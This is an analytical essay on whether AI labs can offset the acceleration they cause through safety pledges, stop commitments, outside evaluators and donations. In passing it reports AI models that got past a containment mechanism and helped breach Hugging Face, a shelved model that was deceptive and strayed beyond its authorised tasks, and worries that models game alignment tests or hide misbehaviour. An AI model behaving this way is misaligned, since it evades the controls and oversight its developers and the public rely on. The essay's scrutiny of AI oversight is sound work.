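The most useful records would show when each lab first reached a given capability internally, since release dates also depend on marketing and safety testing. If a rival matched the leader two months later without copying it or hurrying to catch up, the leader's A would be about two months. If the rival was reacting to the leader, A would be larger. Comparing budgets and release plans from before and after a competitor's launch could show whether a lab was reacting.

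Investors could say whether they would otherwise have put the same money into another lab, and new staff could say whether they would otherwise have worked on frontier AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured how much AI speeds up research inside a lab, but this measurement does not include the lab's effect on its rivals.

Until such records exist, a lab has much the same freedom as the developer of a forest carbon project who chooses its reference area. The lab can choose which rivals to compare itself with, guess how far behind they were and assume that they would not have reacted. Each choice can reduce A towards zero. Researchers later checked the forest claims against similar unprotected land, but they cannot check a lab's claims this way because there is no second AI industry that developed without the lab.

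Outsiders can still compare what a lab tells different audiences. A lab has reason to tell investors that competitors will struggle to catch up, and to tell critics that those competitors would have developed the same capabilities anyway. A lab that describes a one-year lead in its share prospectus should not assume a one-month lead when it calculates how much acceleration to offset.

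## Do labs keep their safety commitments?

Some of the safety work that might offset a lab's acceleration has not happened yet. Labs have promised future compute for safety research, and some have promised to stop or slow down if their models become too dangerous. How much these promises offset acceleration depends on whether labs keep them.

### What makes a pledge worth counting?

Suppose one lab announces that it takes safety seriously and will invest heavily in it. Another pledges to use at least 10 percent of its research compute in 2027 for safety research, under a published definition, and to pay $500 million to an independent fund if it falls short. Outsiders can never tell whether the first lab has kept its word. The second pledge is specific and dated, an auditor could check it, and breaking it would be expensive. If the lab would otherwise have used less than 10 percent, keeping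 the pledge also means giving up compute for other research. A promise to do what the lab would have done anyway adds nothing, because that work belongs in S₀.

A pledge should also be hard to withdraw, just as a carbon offset should be permanent. A lab can cancel most pledges by announcing it, but it cannot undo the acceleration it caused by bringing a capability forward, because rivals have seen what is possible and investors have responded. A cautious accounting method could hold back part of each pledge, as crediting programmes do with forest credits. If labs kept about half of their pledges, a promise of 100 researcher-years would count as 50 until the work was done.

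Such a reserve works badly when many forests burn in the same year. Labs could also break their safety pledges all at once, because a close race gives each of them a reason to, and safety work may matter most during such a race.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

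The pledge had a number and an end date, but it covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has since acquired far more. Suppose a lab's compute triples every year, as OpenAI's spending on compute was due to do in 2026. If the lab gives safety a fifth of its original compute in each of four years, safety gets 2 percent of the lab's total compute over that period. If the lab spreads that fifth across the four years, at 5 percent of its original compute a year, safety gets half a percent.

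For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They all said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, so most of it might not have been due until the fourth year. The sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares.

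The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work on making future ones safe.

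Five U.S. senators then asked OpenAI what it was doing to keep the promise or, if it was not keeping it, what percentage of its compute went to safety. According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise. It added that it had always intended the 20 percent for safety work across the company, not one team, but it did not say how much compute that work had received.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, which wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as separate. If OpenAI now counts all safety research, the promise has become much easier to keep.

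The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the literal promise, and outsiders can't show that OpenAI is keeping it. The team did some research that can count towards S, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The 20 percent figure shouldn't count until OpenAI publishes how much compute it has used.

### Compliance with the White House and Seoul commitments

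In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for danger, protecting them from theft and studying their risks to society. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each company, they looked for public documents showing that it had done what it promised.

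OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The top six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent on this, and 11 scored zero.

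A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. A company may have good reason to keep quiet about its security. Apple also had less time to act, since it signed in July 2024, a year after the first group.

A high score is weak evidence that a company is offsetting capability acceleration. One of the 30 questions is whether a company advances AI safety research, and a company with a handful of safety researchers can earn the same point as one with hundreds. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did after signing, partly to show whether the commitments changed their behaviour. Outsiders so far lack the records to test for this effect, called additionality.

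At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made a stronger promise. Twenty have now agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and managing severe risks, but eight of the twenty had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

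*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified.

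This is a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median score.

The scores depend partly on judgement, and they measure what companies have written down, so a careful lab with a short document could score badly. Vague wording is a bigger problem for the claim that commitments can offset capability acceleration. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, so nobody can show that they have broken those commitments.

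### Promises to stop

A commitment to stop, if kept, could offset acceleration more than safety spending because it would limit acceleration directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published conditions for stopping or holding back, and each later tied its policy more closely to what other developers do.

| Company | Original policy | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training or delay release if its safety measures fall behind its models' capabilities | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone, but a delay if it leads the field and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant |
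| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models whose risk is medium or lower after safeguards, and stop developing any whose risk is still critical | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reaches a warning threshold before safeguards are ready | February 2025: following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections |

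The companies gave similar reasons. Anthropic argued that if it held back, other developers would go ahead anyway. Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer of dangerous models uses them. OpenAI said that before relaxing a requirement in response to a rival, it would confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the decision. It also said it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

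This argument has some merit, because if anyone can already use one company's model to help make a weapon, another company's safeguards prevent less harm. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors could all weaken their standards together. Each could truthfully say that it was no worse than the rest. They also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is making a sensible correction or backing away from its commitments.

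Anthropic's policy did lead to real safeguards. By early 2026, the company's most capable models had protections that its weaker ones lacked, including real-time classifiers and stronger security against theft. The 2026 policy also added a useful public assessment of the company's risks every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rated the danger as low or very low in each of the four areas it examined. It concluded that the company's work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing kept the company in a position to do good.

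This comes close to an explicit offset claim, but Anthropic assessed both the risks and the benefits itself. It also distinguishes between the risk it adds to that created by other developers and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. The added risk can look small simply because rivals are dangerous. The original policy named conditions under which the company would stop, regardless of the benefits it expected from continuing. Outsiders can hold it to those conditions much more easily than to a general judgement about risks and benefits.

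In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes the August 2026 edition of the company's risk report because Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it could have withheld. He also notes that Anthropic reworded its danger thresholds. The threshold for new biological weapons now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and he worries that this leaves out other routes to a weapon.

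Mowshowitz accepts that a lab should sometimes loosen a rule when it has good evidence. But labs originally meant to agree in advance what they would do if a model crossed a threshold. He now expects them to move the threshold, or find a way to ignore it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to be careful with a plainly dangerous model that has not technically crossed it. If he is right, the written thresholds are a poor guide to what labs will do.

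California has given the frameworks some legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every half hour. The fine may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because vague promises are harder to violate.

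### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six technology executives signed the newest joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

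The accord describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

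The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Much of the first layer was not new. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading labs already had such controls, and that these don't always work. For example, an OpenAI model involved in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The other layers could change more, because seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had scored zero on internal audit, and few had described a senior executive in charge of risk.

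A commitment to spend a fixed share of compute on safety would have been easier to count as an offset. Labs could object that they need flexibility because nobody knows yet which safety research will work. In Gan's model, labs lose little by committing to a constant share before they find out, unless the safety work also advances capability. The labs would still have to agree on what counts as safety research, and someone would have to check that they spent the promised share on it.

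According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) without waiting for other labs, but it will pace its development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

### When labs have held back

Labs have also shown restraint that set back their commercial plans. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI has since said that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. According to Basu, Altman also said the company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

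Anthropic says it has also delayed releases for safety. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and big technology companies, although it was adding another 150 organisations.

These decisions are better evidence of caution than a framework is, because the labs gave up sales or publicity to make them. But they are only the cases that outsiders have heard about, and a lab can hold back one model and take too much risk with another. The New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

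### Does a delay count as an offset?

Safety research can offset A, but a delay reduces A itself. If a lab holds back a capability, it may arrive later than it otherwise would have, which makes A smaller. Similarly, a passenger who cancels a flight avoids the emissions and has nothing to offset. A lab that lowers its A because of a delay and also lists the delay as an offset has counted it twice.

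Reducing acceleration (A) can help as much as a large amount of safety research. In the first section's invented example, the lab had a shortfall of 1.5 months after corrections, and one month less acceleration would cut it to half a month. At the same exchange rate, the lab would need 20 extra researcher-years of safety work to make the same improvement. If only 40 percent of the safety work it funded was extra, it would have to pay for 50 researcher-years to get those 20.

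OpenAI had a commercial reason not to sell a model that deceived its users, but its motive for the delay doesn't affect A, which depends on when capabilities arrive.

How much A falls depends on what happens during the delay. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If Astra was at least as capable as the shelved model, the public waited less than two months longer for that level of capability. If a rival reached that level in the meantime, A fell by even less.

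A lab that keeps a model for its own use may not slow down. Mowshowitz describes Model 2, an Anthropic model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company will use only internally. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Keeping it private may prevent misuse and put less pressure on rivals. But if the model speeds up Anthropic's research, the company's next models will still arrive sooner.

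## Can outsiders verify what a lab claims?

Nearly all the figures for labs' safety work come from the labs themselves, which have an interest in looking good. Carbon markets use outside auditors to check similar claims, but project developers choose and pay those auditors, who have often approved weak claims. AI labs are only now starting to give outsiders access. Some parts of an offset claim are much easier to check than others.

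### Spending, labels and effects

Suppose a lab claims that it used 6 percent of its research compute for safety research, and that this work offset two months of acceleration. A verifier would have to check whether the lab used the compute as stated, whether the work was safety research, and whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

Claims about spending are the easiest to check, because labs keep payrolls and logs of what runs on their chips. A verifier with access to the logs could pick 1,000 chip-hours at random and look up what each was for. If 6 percent of the lab's chip-hours went to safety work, 95 percent of such samples would show a share between 4.5 and 7.5 percent. A lab that had used only 3 percent would almost never get a result in that range.

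But someone has to decide which of those hours count as safety research. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate relied on best-effort labels. A verifier would need to have a published definition, read research plans, and talk to the people who ran the experiments. Two reviewers could label the same sample without seeing the lab's labels or each other's. If one counted 60 hours as safety work and the other counted 35, their disagreement would matter more than the sampling error. Some disagreements would remain, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capabilities.

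Checking the effect of a lab's safety work is harder still, because the verifier would have to estimate how dangerous the lab's models would have been without it, and nobody knows how to measure that danger well even in the models that exist. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR but was writing for herself, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks outside evaluators should aim to verify labs' claims, but worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is a science to support either.

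### What changed when plants stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence on who should pay a verifier comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluting plants had to hire an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff remeasured a random sample of the plants to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

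Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

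The old system in Gujarat closely resembles a lab choosing and paying its own evaluator, so the result is a good reason to distrust that arrangement. The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it is less clear which change produced the result. The regulator could also punish plants, which probably explains why honest reports led to less pollution. An AI evaluator's report is usually not backed by any power to punish the lab.

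Gujarat's remedy would also work better for checking a lab's safety spending than for checking the effects of that spending. Independent staff could return to a chimney and measure it again, and a second verifier could take a new sample from a lab's compute logs, but no instrument can recheck how much danger a research project removed. Assigning auditors at random would also be difficult, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Paying auditors from a central pool and making surprise checks don't require many auditors, so labs could adopt those measures first.

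### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has had the closest look so far at how fast a lab is progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, including training metrics, training compute, forecasts and test scores for unreleased models. METR called this access unprecedented. However, Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

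Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's combined benchmark score rose 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

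METR could publish these conclusions but little of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and could help its rivals speed up. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

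Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit for anyone worried about acceleration, because publishing the details would add to leakage if they helped rivals go faster. But the same details would help outsiders estimate how much Anthropic speeds up the field, and the company decides which ones they see. It also has a commercial interest in secrecy, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged when he defended the redactions. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He suggested that Congress demand the full version.

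METR's access revealed something that outsiders could not have found. Brinsa compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

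The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic will consider it met once progress reaches twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

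An offset account depends even more on how a lab divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to examine this split at Anthropic, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been an independent test of the 6 percent figure. Without it, outsiders can learn a good deal from the assessment about Anthropic's speed, but nothing new about its safety spending.

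### Stronger evidence that readers cannot see

In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion, largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to its review.

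Readers could follow that criticism. In November, METR thought it had good private evidence for its conclusions, but readers could not see most of it. The terms for outside reviews have varied a lot during 2026.

| Review | What METR relied on | What Anthropic could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four labs, February to March | Information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Almost nothing important to the conclusions, unless the report noted it |
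| Risk report, reviewed in May | The report and some non-public material | No specific redactions, but the report relied heavily on non-public evidence |
| Misalignment section of a risk report, October | Anthropic's internal report only | It could veto the whole review, but removed nothing |
| Speed of research, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information, including most of the best evidence |

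METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the labs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October terms. Redactions were heaviest in the review of research speed, where the evidence would be most useful to competitors. An offset account needs that kind of evidence to estimate acceleration, so it may always be harder to check than an ordinary safety claim.

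### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to a more permanent arrangement, in which embedded evaluators would have ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they can follow the decisions behind a model and speak directly to staff. A verifier would need this kind of access to judge whether an experiment was really safety research.

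The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. A team from METR followed in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessment results, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and talking to several other organisations. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's research-speed assessment does not fully test the new arrangement, because nine of its eleven weeks came before this announcement.

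By early December 2026, evaluators had started work, but there were no agreed standards for what they could see or how they should report it. The voluntary White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require audits and embedded evaluators. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can change the terms of its arrangement with evaluators or end it.

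It is unclear whether embedded evaluators will report on safety spending. Anthropic considers some information, such as compute and training information, too commercially sensitive to publish. It says evaluators should see this material and share "reasoned conclusions" about risk instead. Outsiders could reasonably ask for a conclusion such as "the safety share was between 4 and 7 percent," which would reveal very little to a rival.

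### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture does not clearly meet this standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture could have a reason to be lenient even if it is too large to depend on one client. The auditors in Gujarat also had many clients, and a reputation for leniency would have helped them keep all of them.

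METR avoids the payment problem but still depends on the labs for access. It has acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. Evaluators and labs also hire from the same small group of people. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Charitable money is less directly tied to the labs. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, to the nonprofit Redwood Research. Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan therefore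 argues that independent scrutiny of AI labs increasingly depends on what those labs are worth.

This bias is easy to exaggerate. A donor who got rich from Anthropic shares cannot deny an evaluator access to the company, and may be giving the money precisely because they worry about AI. METR has also published findings that Anthropic probably did not welcome. The bias may affect which questions donors fund more than how evaluators answer them. Every donor whose fortune is in AI would probably lose money if an evaluator found that the whole industry should slow down, whereas evidence that one lab is careless may raise its competitors' share prices.

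Government funding would help with that, though governments have their own reasons to want a fast-growing AI industry. Labs could also pay into a central pool that a separate body spends, as in Gujarat. They could easily afford it. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. That averages $200 million a year, about what it spent on compute and infrastructure every four days in the first half of 2026.

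### Can anyone score safety research in advance?

Even a well-funded, independent verifier would need a way to estimate the value of the research. A carbon programme can wait and see what happens to a forest, but a lab that wants to offset this year's acceleration needs some idea now of which safety projects will matter.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models can make such judgements. They gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human experts. With 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the best model may have done little better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November, and two newer models scored near chance, while GPT-6.2 Astra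 scored below it.

The human score is more encouraging. A majority vote of five experts would match the labels about 92 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent, though experts who trained in the same field probably make many of the same mistakes. The labels also record what experts think of a proposal, not what the research achieved. Even years after seeing the results, people in AI safety still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback did more good than harm.

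Related tests suggest that models approve too many weak research proposals and write proposals that are too vague. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' assessments of research proposals with those of experts. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, identified only 5.4 percent of the weak proposals. A harsher prompt raised this to 55.6 percent but reduced the share of sound proposals it accepted from 100 percent to 74.4 percent. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published the following year. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely reached the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked the models' proposals down most on likelihood of success.

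Expert panels may therefore be good enough to help a lab choose between two grants. They are much less suited to certifying an offset, because ranking two projects does not show how many months of acceleration either would cancel.

### Comparing the pace of safety and capability research

Some researchers would track the pace of capability and safety research instead of valuing projects one by one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and whether it helps capability work more than safety work. The simplest for a lab to collect are AI's test scores on capability and safety research tasks, and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. Randomised trials, in which some researchers work with AI and others without it, would be more reliable but take much more effort. They also propose tracking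 researcher headcounts, which outsiders could estimate from public sources, and the distribution of compute, which labs could report to governments in confidence.

These comparisons are becoming important because the amount of work done in a researcher-year is changing. Suppose AI makes a lab's capability researchers six times as productive and its safety researchers three times as productive. If the lab employs the same number of each as before, its headcount will show no change, but the ratio of safety work to capability work will have halved. Chan and colleagues think this could happen because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour, and so may be harder to speed up.

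They recommend using several metrics together because each, including surveys, has weaknesses. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If a lab's safety team reported a similar speed-up, a verifier would still need to find out whether the team was reducing danger any faster.

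## How much safety funding would balance the account?

Nobody has measured the exchange rate e, the number of months of acceleration that a researcher-year of safety work cancels. The closest published estimates are of how many dollars someone should donate to AI safety for each dollar they spend on an AI subscription. These estimates come from subscribers who feel uneasy about paying for AI models.

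### What subscribers offer to pay

In 2023, Jeffrey Ladish donated one dollar for every dollar he paid for ChatGPT. In the comments on *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, he admitted that he had no principled reason for that ratio, except that it was an obvious one for people to settle on. A commenter in another forum thread thought $10 a year, or about 4 cents per dollar spent, would more than cover a $20 monthly subscription. When asked to justify this, the commenter said they hadn't really thought about it and weren't going to.

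Michael Dickens (2025) made a more serious attempt in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* His model estimates that offsetting each dollar spent on a subscription costs an average of 87 cents, with a median of 6 cents.

| Estimate | Donation per dollar spent | Donation per year for a $20 monthly subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish | $1.00 | $240 |
| Dickens, mean | $0.87 | $209 |
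| Dickens, median | $0.06 | $14 |
| Forum commenter | $0.04 | $10 |

None of these estimates starts from a probability of catastrophe. Neel Nanda, commenting on Ladish's post, explained why that may not matter much. If AI is more dangerous, a subscription does more harm, but work that reduces the danger also does more good, so the ratio between them stays about the same. People who disagree about the danger could therefore still agree on a rate, as long as they agreed on how hard the danger is to reduce.

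### One dollar through the model

Dickens assumes that a subscription does harm by helping an AI company raise money, which it then spends. His model has four steps:

1. An extra dollar of revenue raises the company's valuation by about $7, the typical ratio for a startup in 2025.
2. The company raises and spends 5 to 20 percent of that extra valuation, or between $0.35 and $1.40.
3. Frontier AI companies will spend $66 billion in 2026, so the extra spending is between 5 and 21 trillionths of the total.
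4. The subscriber owes the same fraction of what it would cost to cancel all the harm these companies do.

For the last step, Dickens assumes that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, or $0.3 billion to $10 billion a year. The subscriber then owes between a sixth of a cent per dollar, using the lowest value for every input, and 21 cents, using the highest.

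The median of 6 cents falls within this range, but the mean of 87 cents is far above it. The model treats its inputs as uncertain, and a few very expensive possibilities can raise the mean without moving the median. For example, if the offset costs 6 cents in nine of ten equally likely cases and $8.16 in the tenth, the median is 6 cents and the mean is 87 cents.

Even a revenue multiple of 36, at which Anthropic had recently raised money, gives only $1.09 when combined with the highest values for the other inputs. If half the results are 6 cents or less and none is above $1.09, the mean can't be more than 58 cents. The model must therefore give some weight to values well outside the ranges that Dickens describes.

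Someone who wants to cancel the expected harm should pay the mean, but the mean depends mostly on the extreme cases, which have the least evidence behind them. Dickens decided to round the mean up and donate $240 a year, the same rate as Ladish.

### The model with current figures

Dickens made his forecast in October 2025, and AI companies have grown much faster than he expected. OpenAI expects $35 billion of revenue and $45 billion of cash burn this year, which implies about $80 billion of spending (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, or $70 billion a year at that rate, including some non-cash charges (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Each company is spending more than Dickens forecast for the whole industry.

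Part of the error came from Dickens's method, which estimated spending from the money companies had raised and left out their revenue. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had $13 billion of revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Dickens also seems to have made an arithmetic mistake, because the assumptions he lists give $84 billion instead of $66 billion.

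OpenAI and Anthropic had about half of the five largest labs' computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. If they also account for half of the spending, the five labs together now spend about $300 billion a year.

The first two steps of the model are better supported. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, and Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

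| Input | Dickens's figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation per dollar of yearly revenue | $7 | $22 | $36 |
| Share of valuation raised | 5 to 20 percent | 5.4 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Extra spending per dollar of revenue | $0.35 to $1.40 | $1.20 | $0.57 |

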